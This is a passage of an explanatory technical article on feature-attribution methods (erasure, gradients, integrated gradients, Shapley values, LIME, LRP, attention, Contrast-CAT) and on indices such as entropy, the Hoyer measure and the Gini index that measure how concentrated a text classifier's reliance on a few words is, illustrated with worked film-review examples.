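# Measuring how far a neural text classifier relies on a few words of its input

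## What it means for a text classifier to rely on a few words

A text classifier is a program that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a piece of text. People use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, find abusive comments, and sort customer reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. Many current classifiers are neural networks, which are layers of arithmetic whose constants, the weights, come from training on texts that people have already labelled. Nobody writes down the rules by which a trained network reaches a label, so it takes experiment or calculation to find out which parts of the text led to the label, and how many. A network may label a long review favourable because of one adjective or because of many small signs scattered through it, and we can't tell which from the label alone.

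The example throughout is an invented sentence from a film review: "the plot is thin but the acting is a masterpiece". It has ten words, and its correct label is positive. "Thin" counts against the film, "masterpiece" counts heavily for it, and a human reader can tell from "but" that the second half matters more. Sentences like this are hard for classifiers. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, listed them among the patterns that led recurrent networks into error.

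### From words to a probability

A neural network computes with numbers, so it first converts each word into a list of numbers called a word vector. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. Kim (2014), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification*, used vectors of 300 numbers, which other researchers had computed from 100 billion words of news text. The network then combines the vectors of all the words into a summary of the text, and a last layer turns this summary into one score per label. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

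Suppose the last layer gives the example sentence a score of 2 for positive and 0 for negative. Since e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, the probability of positive is 7.39 / 8.39, or about 0.88. To see how good or bad that is, researchers usually compute the loss

S = −log P(correct label),

with the natural logarithm. Here S = −log 0.88, about 0.13. A probability of 1 for the correct label would give a loss of 0, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches 0. If someone deleted "masterpiece" and the probability of positive fell to 0.27, the loss would rise to about 1.31. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe training, for the related task of predicting the next word, as the lowering of the average of this same quantity.

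S depends on the correct label, which may not be the label that the network gives. When a network is wrong, deleting a word can therefore lower the loss. (Li and colleagues call S a log-likelihood, but with the minus sign in front it is a loss, and smaller is better.)

### How a word reaches the decision

Networks differ mainly in the middle step, which combines many word vectors into one summary. Five designs, or architectures, recur in the literature.

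A simple recurrent network takes the words one at a time, from left to right, and keeps a single vector, the hidden state. At each word, it computes a new hidden state from the old one and the word's vector. According to lecture slides from Stanford (2022), the basic way to classify a sentence is to pass the final hidden state to the last layer. In the example, "masterpiece" enters at the last step, while any contribution from "thin" must persist through six more updates.

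A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a recurrent network with a separate memory and a set of gates. A gate is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each word and uses to scale what it keeps in memory, adds to it or passes on. The network can use gate values near 1 to carry information about an early word almost unchanged across many steps, and values near 0 to exclude a word that is irrelevant to the label.

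A bidirectional LSTM is a pair of LSTMs, one running from the first word to the last and the other from the last to the first. The classifier uses both to make its decision, so only a few processing steps separate words at either end of the text from that decision.

A convolutional network works on windows of neighbouring words. Kim's version has 300 filters, 100 each for windows of three, four and five words. A filter is a set of weights that yields one number for each window, and the network keeps only the largest number from each filter, a step called max-pooling. The example sentence contains 21 such windows, and each filter passes on a value from just one of them. The network can still draw on many words, because the 300 filters can pick out different windows and together cover the whole sentence. With average pooling, which *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*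 (2015) ranks as the second most common pooling operation, every window contributes to the result.

A transformer updates the vectors of all the words together, in a series of layers. In each layer, the new vector for a word includes a weighted mixture of the other words' vectors, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. This operation is called attention. It lets "masterpiece" affect the vector for "plot" within a single layer, however far apart the two words are. The last layer usually uses the vector of a marker at the front of the text, or an average over all positions. BERT, the transformer in many of the studies discussed here, comes already trained on a large body of unlabelled text.

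### Three meanings of reliance

Saying that a classifier relied on "masterpiece" when it labelled the example positive could mean that the label changes if the word is removed. Words whose removal changes the prediction form a flipping set, and writers who borrow from causal analysis call such words necessary. It could also mean that the label stays the same if "masterpiece" is kept and the other nine words are removed, in which case the word is a sufficient set on its own. Or it could mean that "masterpiece" carries most of the total importance. This last meaning requires an importance score for each word, which measures how much the word affected the output. There are many kinds of attribution methods for producing these scores. The simplest is erasure, which deletes one word and records how far the output moves.

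These meanings often agree, but they can differ. An example is the two-word review "gripping masterpiece", given to three imaginary classifiers that label a text positive when they assign the positive class a probability above 0.5.

| Classifier | Both words | "gripping" only | "masterpiece" only | Neither word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
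| C | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |

Classifier A still gives a positive label when either word is removed, so each word is sufficient and neither is necessary. Classifier B changes its label when either word is removed, so both words are necessary and neither is sufficient alone. Erasure gives each word a score of 0.02 under A and 0.65 under B, which is half of the total importance in both cases. The division of importance alone therefore cannot distinguish the two classifiers.

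Classifier C is a counterexample in the opposite direction. Deleting "masterpiece" lowers its score by 0.35 and deleting "gripping" lowers it by 0.01, so "masterpiece" has about 97 per cent of the importance. By that standard, C relies almost completely on one word. But without "masterpiece", C still classifies the review as positive, with a score of 0.60, because of "gripping", which has only 3 per cent of the importance.

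Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, work out the general versions of A and B. If a classifier's output is the largest of several separate pieces of evidence, their search procedure returns each piece as a sufficient set of its own. If the output is the smallest, the procedure returns one set that contains them all. The first pattern occurs in real texts. In a beer review that a network had rated positive for aroma, they found three sufficient sets with no words in common. For a text like that, there may be no single answer to which few words the network relied on.

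Necessity and sufficiency are also matters of degree. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) measures both by how far the probability of the predicted label falls. Comprehensiveness is the fall when a chosen group of words is removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only that group is kept. For "masterpiece" under classifier C, comprehensiveness is 0.35 and sufficiency is 0.01. The sufficiency figure is easy to misread, because a low value means that the words do suffice.

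The disagreement also occurs in trained classifiers. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) describes a convolutional network that classified questions by the type of answer they required. For "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?", several words and phrases contributed to the label "number", including "denver" and "from denver", but only "far is" and "how far is" were sufficient to produce it.

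Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022) give a more consequential example, from hate speech detection, in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*. A good detector should treat "women" as necessary in "I hate women", because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but not as sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hate speech either. They estimated both properties by having a language model rewrite parts of each sentence and counting how often the label changed. Two of their classifiers, both BERT models but trained on different datasets of abusive language, gave the word "Muslims" nearly the same average importance under SHAP, a widely used attribution method: 0.39 and 0.37. The word's sufficiency was 0.82 for the first classifier and 0.41 for the second, and its necessity was 0.65 for the first and 0.83 for the second. The gap in necessity is modest compared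 with the spread across test sentences, but the gap in sufficiency is large, and it went with a difference in behaviour that the SHAP scores did not reveal. The first classifier flagged 78 per cent of neutral or friendly sentences about Muslims, while the second flagged 22 per cent.

Words that are sufficient for a classifier may also look like poor evidence to a person. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, cite earlier findings that models can stay confident after most of a text is removed, even when the few remaining words appear nonsensical to people.

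### Level and concentration

Classifiers A and B had the same division of importance, but B's scores were more than thirty times as large. Two properties of a list of scores are at work here. The level is how large the scores are overall. The concentration is how unevenly they fall on the words, and it depends only on each word's share: the absolute value of its score divided by the sum of the absolute values in that text. (Absolute values are needed because a word like "thin" may push against the correct label and get a score of the opposite sign.)

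In the ten-word example, a network might score "masterpiece" at 0.6, "thin" at 0.2 in absolute value, and each of the other eight words at 0.025. The total is 1.0, so "masterpiece" has 60 per cent of it. A second network with every score three times as large gives "masterpiece" 1.8, which is still 60 per cent of the total. A third gives "masterpiece" 1.8 and each of the other nine words 0.6, so the share for "masterpiece" is only 25 per cent. Comparing only the scores for "masterpiece" would put the second and third networks level, well above the first, even though the first and second are equally concentrated and the third is far more diffuse. A higher score for a sentiment word shows that the network is more sensitive to that word, but whether it relies on fewer words depends on the scores of all the others.

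So far this section has described per-text concentration, which is how unevenly importance is spread over the words of one input. Vocabulary concentration is how unevenly importance is spread over the vocabulary when the scores from a whole dataset are pooled. Suppose a classifier labels a thousand reviews and a single word carries all the importance in each one. Per-text concentration is then at its maximum. Vocabulary concentration is also at its maximum if that word is always "masterpiece", but it is low if the word is different in every review, because no word then has more than 0.1% of the pooled importance. A classifier that relied equally on "the", "is", "a" and "but" in every text would have low per-text concentration but high vocabulary concentration.

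### Why people measure it

The oldest reason for measuring this reliance is debugging. If a classifier mislabels a review and one word turns out to be responsible, its developer can start looking for the fault there. Atanasova and colleagues mention medical diagnosis and judicial sentencing as fields where this kind of insight has already exposed flaws or biases.

A second motive is to find shortcut words, which predict the label in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. MNLI is a large dataset of sentence pairs, labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Pairs containing "never" are more likely to be labelled as contradictions, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out in *UNMASK* that this does not show that a model trained on the dataset uses the word. They took ten surface patterns that predicted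 labels in MNLI, had a language model edit each pattern out of sample pairs without altering the correct label, and recorded how the classifier's probabilities changed. BERT depended on nine of the ten patterns, and RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, depended on six. A pattern with an odds ratio of 10.01, far above that of "never", had no confirmed effect on either model. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so each measured effect is an upper limit on the effect of that pattern alone.

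RoBERTa has essentially the same architecture as BERT and differs mainly in its pretraining, so Ravuru and Srivastava seem to go too far in describing the gap between the two as one between architectures. The gap is better evidence that training alone can change which shortcuts a network uses.

When Ravuru and Srivastava applied the same procedure to film reviews, with one BERT model per dataset, it confirmed none of the 13 word patterns they could test. They had expected this, since the task is about words of praise and blame. BERT may still rely on such words. An edit that removes "masterpiece" but keeps the review favourable will generally leave or add other praise, and BERT can base its label on that.

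The remaining reason to measure this reliance is to explain why one architecture outperforms another. Li and colleagues suggested that LSTMs beat simple recurrent networks at sentiment partly because gates help them focus on the words that express it. Greater focus here means that the scores are more concentrated on those words, which larger scores for them are not enough to establish.

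## How each word is given an importance score

The share of importance given to "masterpiece" depends on the attribution method as well as the classifier. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions, for instance about what it means for a word to be absent. Different methods can give very different results. In an experiment they cite, with six methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means both explanations rank the inputs in the same order.

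In the formulas below, x is a text of n words, x₋ᵢ is the same text without word i, and f(x) is the classifier's output for one label, usually a probability.

### Erasure

Erasure scores a word by the change in the output when that word alone goes:

score(i) = f(x) − f(x₋ᵢ)

*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) uses this version, with f as the probability of the predicted label, so a positive score means that the word supported the prediction. Li and colleagues use the relative change in the loss instead. The classifier has to run once on the full text and once more for each word.

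Erasure removes one word at a time, so a word's score leaves out any support that the remaining words can replace. Support that requires two words together is counted twice, once for each word. In the review "gripping masterpiece" from the previous section, the two words together raise the probability of a positive label by 0.75 under both classifier A and classifier B. Their erasure scores add up to 0.04 under A, where either word is enough, and to 1.30 under B, where both are needed. Ranking words by erasure score therefore favours words that have no substitute in the text, which are not necessarily the words that contribute most to the prediction.

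The scores can also change abruptly when the text changes. Feng and colleagues repeatedly removed the lowest-scoring word from a question given to a reading-comprehension network, recomputing the erasure scores after each removal. "Advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

### The gradient, and gradient times input

A gradient is a list of slopes. For a given word, it has one number for each entry of the word's vector: the rate at which the output changes as that entry changes. Researchers turn it into a score in two main ways. They take the length of the gradient, √(sum of squared slopes), or they multiply each slope by the corresponding entry of the word vector and add up the products:

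score(i) = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

This product, gradient times input, estimates how far the output would fall if the word's vector shrank to zero and the slopes stayed the same throughout. It therefore approximates erasure, but needs only one forward and one backward pass to score every word, however long the text is. Feng and colleagues used it to save computation, and report that it picked the same words for removal as full erasure did. This is evidence that the two methods agree on which word ranks last, but shares also depend on the sizes of the scores, which could still differ.

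The approximation fails where the output has levelled off (saturation). Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e⁻⁵ˣ. Going from x = 0 to x = 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives x a score of just 0.034. Saturation in the last step, which all words share, shrinks every slope by the same factor, so the words' shares and the concentration don't change. But if saturation occurs only on the route by which "masterpiece" reaches the output, that word loses share to the others, possibly because the evidence from it was so strong.

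### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deal with saturation by averaging the slopes along a path. The path starts at a baseline input x′, which stands for the absence of any evidence, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x:

score(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is a single entry of a word vector, and a word's score is the sum of the scores of its entries. In practice, a program replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline in which every word vector is zero. In the saturated example above, the integral is 0.993, the full rise in the output.

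The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Erasure lacks this property, as the totals of 0.04 and 1.30 show. Completeness does not determine the total used to compute the shares, because that total is the sum of the scores' absolute values. If "masterpiece" scores 0.9 and "thin" scores −0.3, the scores add up to 0.6, but their absolute values add up to 1.2.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the classifier's output at the baseline is near zero, so that the scores account for the whole output. A classifier with two labels cannot meet this condition for both, because their probabilities must add up to 1. If an all-zero baseline gets a probability of 0.7 for the positive label, the scores for a favourable review explain only the rise from 0.7. Sarpong and Commey cite a finding that switching from a zero baseline to an average baseline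 can reverse the sign of most scores.

### Shapley values and LIME

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a text, the procedure starts with all words absent and adds them one by one in some order, crediting each word with the change in the output when it enters. The word's score is its average credit over all possible orders. With v(S) for the output when only the words in the set S are present,

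score(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain word i. These scores are complete as well: they add up to the output for the full text minus the output with no words. The trouble is the cost. Ten words have 1,024 subsets and more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually sample. Atanasova and colleagues, for example, used a version with a fixed number of random perturbations. A word that never changes the output still scores exactly zero. But a word that raises the output in some contexts and lowers it in others, with a true average of zero, will usually get a small score above or below zero. Such errors do not cancel once one takes absolute values, so a small sample can make the list look flatter than it should.

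Integrated gradients can give all the credit to one input when Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who introduced integrated gradients, show this with a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, using inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input because the output equals that input along the entire path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half the credit because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either result somewhat subjective.

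If the function instead returns the larger of the same two inputs, integrated gradients give the inputs scores of 0 and 3, and Shapley values give them 0.5 and 2.5. Max pooling in a convolutional network computes this kind of maximum.

LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour near one text. It deletes random groups of words, records the classifier's output for each shortened text, and finds the weights w that minimise

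Σ π(z) [f(z) − (w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ)]².

Here zᵢ is 1 if word i is in the shortened text z and 0 otherwise, and π(z) is larger for texts closer to the original. The weight wᵢ is the score of word i. LIME's original form also limits how many words can have nonzero weights. This limit makes the scores more concentrated regardless of the classifier, so anyone who computes a concentration index from LIME scores needs to know the limit.

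### A worked case: two words, either of which is enough

For the earlier review "gripping masterpiece", an idealised version of classifier A outputs 1 if at least one of the two words is present and 0 if neither is.

Erasure gives both "gripping" and "masterpiece" a score of 0, because deleting either one alone leaves the output at 1. The Shapley value averages each word's contribution over the two orders in which the words can be added. In each order, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each word scores one half.

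LIME's scores depend on how much weight it gives to texts that differ more from the original. Suppose a text with one word deleted has w times the weight of the full text, and the empty text has w² times. LIME then gives each word a score of w/(1 + w). This score is one half, the same as the Shapley value, when all four texts have equal weight. It is one fifth when w is a quarter, and it approaches 0, the erasure score, as w approaches 0.

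The gradient depends on what the network computes between 0 and 1, where no actual text lies. The network might add the two inputs and cap the sum at 1. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a small network of this kind to show that erasure and gradients fail in the same way. With both words present, the sum is 2, which is above the cap, so the slope is 0 for both. On the path that integrated gradients takes from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum reaches the cap halfway. Each slope is 1 up to that point and 0 after it, so each word gets a score of one half.

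| Method | "gripping" | "masterpiece" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, capped sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, w = 1/4 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 |
| LIME, w = 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, capped sum | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

A real classifier has a smooth output, so the slopes are small instead of zero, and they shrink as the output becomes more saturated. Suppose the raw score for positive, relative to negative, is −3 plus 6 for each word. The probability of positive is then 0.9999 with both words, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with none. With both words present, gradient times input is about 0.0007 for each. If the raw score is instead −1 plus 2 for each word, each of the four texts keeps its label, but gradient times input with both words present is 0.09, more than a hundred times as large.

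Redundancy can therefore hide a classifier's reliance on a word under one scoring method but not another. This affects concentration once the text contains another word that matters. Suppose "unmissable" supplies half of the output by itself, and either "gripping" or "masterpiece" is enough to supply the other half. Erasure gives "unmissable" 0.5 and the others 0, so the share of "unmissable" is 100 per cent. Its Shapley value is also 0.5, but the other two words get 0.25 each, so its share is 50 per cent. Erasure makes the classifier appear to depend on a single word because removing either "gripping" or "masterpiece" alone doesn't change the output. This could happen often with long reviews, which tend to repeat their praise.

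### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with the output score and passes it back through the network layer by layer. Each unit divides its relevance R among the units that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the value of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to unit j. Programs add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. A word's score is the sum of the relevance that reaches the entries of its vector.

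In many networks, LRP adds nothing to gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input when every activation function is made of straight-line pieces. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the original LRP rules as equivalent to gradient times input up to a scaling factor, which doesn't affect shares.

LSTMs are different because they use curved activation functions and their gates multiply one quantity by another. If a gate of 0.5 scales a content value of 2, the product is 1, but gradient times input credits the gate with 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the content with 2 × 0.5 = 1, for a total of 2. The usual LRP rule for recurrent networks avoids this double counting by assigning all the relevance to the content and none to the gate. For example, an LSTM might use "but" in "the plot is thin but the acting is a masterpiece" to close a gate on what it has stored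 about "thin". The rule gives "but" no credit for that, although deleting it might change the output considerably. The rule therefore tends to concentrate the scores on words that carry content.

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also works backwards through the layers, but it uses differences from a reference input instead of slopes. A gate on the flat part of its curve can therefore still pass importance back. For the capped sum, DeepLIFT gives each word a score of one half. When a network takes the smaller of two inputs, however, DeepLIFT's simpler rule assigns all the importance to one of them, so Shrikumar and colleagues added another rule to correct this.

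Sundararajan and colleagues criticize LRP and DeepLIFT because both methods can give different scores for two networks that produce identical outputs for every input. This matters when comparing architectures, because a difference in scores might come only from the networks' internal structure.

### Attention weights

Some classifiers compute something that already looks like a list of shares. Shickel and Rashidi (2020), in *Sequential Interpretability*, describe the usual arrangement for a recurrent network. An attention layer compares each hidden state hₜ with a learned set of weights W, and softmax turns the results into positive numbers that add up to 1:

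αₜ = exp(W · hₜ) / Σᵢ exp(W · hᵢ)

The summary of the text is then the sum of the hidden states, each multiplied by its α. αₜ is an unreliable measure of the importance of word t, because hₜ also contains information about other words, and a large weight on a vector that the last layer ignores has no effect on the label. The exponential also exaggerates differences between words, so a lead of 2 in the comparison becomes a weight 7.39 times as large. No weight can be negative, so a word that counted against the label looks like one that supported it.

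In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent classifiers with attention layers. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradient and erasure scores. For many texts, they could also replace the learned weights with very different ones and leave the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that attention weights do not in general explain a prediction.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with all its other weights, so altering the attention weights afterwards for one text at a time does not show that a trained network could have had the altered ones. As a stricter test, they trained complete networks to reproduce the original predictions with different attention weights. They also pointed out that a second explanation does not make the first one false. On some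 of the datasets, though, networks with equal attention weights on all words did about as well as those with learned attention, so the learned weights could explain little there.

This is partly a disagreement about whether an explanation has to be unique, but the experiments matter more for measuring concentration. If very different weights lead to the same prediction, or equal weights work as well as learned ones, then a sharp peak in the learned weights is poor evidence that the decision needed only a few words.

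A transformer produces many sets of attention weights. The basic version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, and every head computes weights for every position. Averaging over heads can make attention look less concentrated than it is in the individual heads. If one head puts all its weight on "masterpiece" and another puts all its weight on "thin", the average is split evenly between the two words.

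Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, provide later evidence on transformers. They deleted tokens (words or pieces of words) in order of their last-layer attention weights, first from most to least attended and then in the opposite order. At each stage from 10 to 90 per cent deleted, they recorded how far the label's probability had fallen, and they summarised the falls as an area under the curve. For BERT on Amazon reviews, the area was 0.424 when the most attended tokens were deleted first and 0.133 when the least attended were, so the weights carried information about which tokens mattered. For Llama-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, deleting the least attended tokens first gave the larger area on all five datasets, so reversing the attention order would have ranked the tokens better. On SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the area was 0.244 with the most attended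 tokens deleted first and 0.334 with the least attended deleted first.

### Choices that often go unstated

Two studies can name the same method but compute different scores, and one reason is that they may score different labels. Feng and colleagues score the predicted label, while Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, score the correct one. This matters only when the classifier is wrong. Even then, if there are two labels and the output is a probability, the scores only change sign, because any probability one label loses goes to the other. Each word's share of the total importance stays the same. This no longer holds with three labels or with log-probabilities.

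A word's importance score depends on the form of the output used to compute it. Suppose the raw score for positive, relative to negative, is 0 with neither word present, and that "masterpiece" adds 3 and "gripping" adds 1. The table shows the share of importance that erasure gives to "masterpiece".

| Output | Share of "masterpiece" |
|---|---|
| Raw score, positive minus negative | 75% |
| Probability of positive | 90% |
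| Log-probability of positive | 91% |
| Log-probability of negative | 74% |

Using probability as the output inflates the larger share here because the classifier is confident. If both contributions were a tenth as large, the probability would stay near 0.5 and the share would return to 75 per cent. A more confident network can therefore look more concentrated under erasure even if the raw contributions are in the same proportion. Gradient times input gives 75 per cent in all four rows because changing which output is measured multiplies every slope by the same factor.

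Gradient methods must also reduce the hundreds of numbers for each word vector to a single score. A signed sum lets positive and negative entries cancel, while a norm (the square root of the sum of squares) does not. Suppose word vectors have just two entries, and the products of slope and input are 3 and −3 for one word and 1 and 1 for another. The sums are 0 and 2, so the second word gets all of the importance. The norms are 4.24 and 1.41, so the first word gets 75 per cent. Norms also tend to make the scores in a long list more even, because a norm is near zero only when every entry is.

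Atanasova and colleagues compared the norm with the average, which gives each word the same share of importance as the signed sum. They combined several tests of explanation quality into a score between 0 and 1. For BERT on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs like those in MNLI, gradient times input scored 0.796 with the norm and 0.364 with the average. They suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences. But the plain gradient scored almost as well with the average (0.772) as with the norm (0.781), so positive and negative values cancelling out seems a likelier cause, provided that their software dropped the plain gradient's signs before averaging.

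BERT and its relatives split rare words into pieces, each with its own score. If a word has four pieces scoring 0.1 each and its neighbour is a single piece scoring 0.2, the split word ranks higher when its scores are added, but lower when they are averaged or only the largest is used. Keeping the pieces separate makes the list of scores longer and usually more even. Researchers also have to decide whether to count the markers that a transformer places around a text, since these can have scores too.

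There are several ways to remove a word. Deleting it brings the neighbouring words together and shifts the position of everything after it. Replacing it with a blank or a mask symbol keeps the positions, but although BERT was pretrained with a mask symbol, an LSTM trained from scratch may not have one. Atanasova and colleagues replaced words with zeros. All of these methods produce inputs unlike the training texts, which may cause some of the change in the output. The alternative is to average over words that could plausibly fill the gap, as Balkır and colleagues did with their language model. Sarpong and Commey note that drawing replacements from a fixed distribution gives the same result as averaging over plausible values in context only when the inputs are independent of one another, which the words of a sentence are not.

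Du and colleagues are unusually explicit about such choices. They computed integrated gradients of the correct label's probability from an all-zero baseline, in 50 steps, and used a norm to reduce each vector to a single score. The norm destroys completeness, so the scores no longer add up to the change in the output. They also applied the method only to the classification head, the part of the network that follows BERT. BERT has already mixed information from the whole sentence into the head's input at the position of "masterpiece", so the score measures the importance of that position at least as much as that of the word.

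### Methods for transformers in 2025 and 2026

The older families remain in use, and Sarpong and Commey organise their 2026 taxonomy around most of them. Newer methods for transformer classifiers tend to combine gradients, attention and the activations, which are the vectors that the network computes for each token in each layer. Contrast-CAT, the method of Han and colleagues, scores token i as

score(i) = Σₗ αᵢˡ × Σⱼ [∂f/∂Aᵢˡ × (Aᵢˡ − Rᵢˡ)]ⱼ

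where l runs over the layers and j over the entries of a vector. A is the token's activation, α is the average attention to it, and R is the activation at the same position in a reference text for which the label's score is below 0.001. For the review "It is very slow", which BERT labels negative, one of the reference texts is "Exhilarating, funny and fun." Subtracting R should remove whatever the two texts have in common and leave what is specific to the label. Han and colleagues repeat this with 30 references per class. They then delete the highest-scoring tokens of each resulting list one at a time, keep the lists that lead to the largest falls in probability, and average those.

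They tested it on five transformers, from BERT to Llama-2. The figures below are for BERT and use the deletion measure described above, where a higher value means a better ranking. AttCAT and TIS are earlier methods based on activations. IMDB is a set of full-length film reviews.

| Method and order of deletion | Amazon | Yelp | SST2 | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, highest first | 0.424 | 0.412 | 0.386 | 0.335 |
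| AttCAT, highest first | 0.527 | 0.470 | 0.461 | 0.644 |
| TIS, highest first | 0.560 | 0.494 | 0.463 | 0.618 |
| Contrast-CAT, highest first | 0.703 | 0.687 | 0.654 | 0.738 |
| Attention times its gradient, highest first | 0.054 | 0.045 | 0.109 | 0.075 |
| Attention times its gradient, lowest first | 0.707 | 0.660 | 0.681 | 0.709 |

Contrast-CAT clearly outscored the methods that Han and colleagues count as its closest rivals. It also led on Llama-2, scoring 0.622 on SST2 against 0.395 for AttCAT. It is fairly quick, taking about 2 seconds per text against 23 for TIS. However, its lead may be overstated, because the step that selects lists by deleting tokens is very close to the test. Without that step, Contrast-CAT's average over the four datasets falls from 0.696 to 0.556, only slightly above TIS's 0.534. Han and colleagues also did not compare it with erasure, Shapley values, LIME or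 integrated gradients.

In the last two rows of the table, multiplying attention by its gradient seems to fail completely, but deleting its lowest-scoring tokens first does about as much damage as Contrast-CAT does. This suggests that the much simpler method finds the important tokens nearly as well but gives them the wrong sign, perhaps because of a convention in the software.

Deletion test results also depend only on how the scores rank the tokens. If three tokens have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, squaring the scores leaves the ranking and the test result unchanged, but raises the top token's share from 60 to 78 per cent. A method can therefore do very well on deletion tests and still misrepresent how concentrated the importance is.

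## Summing up a list of scores in one number

An attribution method gives each word in a text a score, so a thousand 200-word reviews produce 200,000 scores. To compare two classifiers, researchers usually reduce each text's list of scores to a single concentration index and average that index over the texts. The choice of index matters because two indices can rank the same pair of lists in opposite orders.

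Most indices start from the words' shares, which Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, write as

pᵢ = |score(i)| / Σⱼ |score(j)|

Suppose an attribution method has scored "the plot is thin but the acting is a masterpiece", and the shares are 0.50 for "masterpiece", 0.20 for "thin", 0.10 for "but", 0.05 each for "plot" and "acting", 0.04 for the first "is", 0.03 for "a", and 0.01 each for the other three words.

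The simplest index is the top-k share, the sum of the k largest shares. Here the top-1 share is 0.50 and the top-3 share is 0.80. This index is easy to explain, but it requires choosing k, and it doesn't show how importance is spread within the top k words or among the rest. If "masterpiece" and "thin" had shares of 0.35 each, the top-3 share would still be 0.80.

### Entropy and the effective number of words

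Entropy uses every share:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

"Masterpiece" contributes 0.5 × 0.693, or 0.347, and the total for the ten words is 1.57 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Entropy is 0 when one word has all the importance, and it reaches its maximum, ln n, when n words have equal shares (2.30 for ten words). High entropy therefore means low concentration. Bhatt and colleagues call this quantity the complexity of an explanation, on the grounds that people cannot take in much information at once.

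Few readers have an intuition for entropy in nats, so it helps to convert it into an effective number of words, e^H. In the example this is 4.8, so the entropy is about the same as for five equally important words. The effective number describes only the scores. Testing whether five words would be enough to preserve the prediction requires further runs of the classifier. Effective complexity is one measure that does this.

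### Squared shares, the Hoyer measure and kurtosis

Another way to use all the shares is to square them and add the squares. In the example the sum is 0.308, of which "masterpiece" alone contributes 0.25. If someone drew two words at random, each time with probabilities equal to the shares, the chance of drawing the same word twice would be 0.308. The reciprocal, 3.2, is a second kind of effective number. It is never larger than the number from entropy, because squaring makes small shares count very little.

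The Hoyer measure rescales the same sum so that it runs from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single important word:

Hoyer = (√n − 1/√Σpᵢ²) / (√n − 1)

For the example, it is (3.16 − 1.80) / 2.16, or 0.63. *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) examines a version of kurtosis that uses fourth powers: Σpᵢ⁴ / (Σpᵢ²)². (The usual statistical definition also subtracts the mean and multiplies by n.) This version gives 0.68 for the example. "Masterpiece" accounts for 97 per cent of the numerator, so kurtosis mostly measures how far the top word stands out from the rest.

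### The Gini index

Economists devised the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, apply it to the absolute values of importance scores. With the shares sorted so that p₍₁₎ is the smallest, the formula in Hurley and Rickard is

G = 1 − 2 Σ p₍ₖ₎ (n − k + ½) / n

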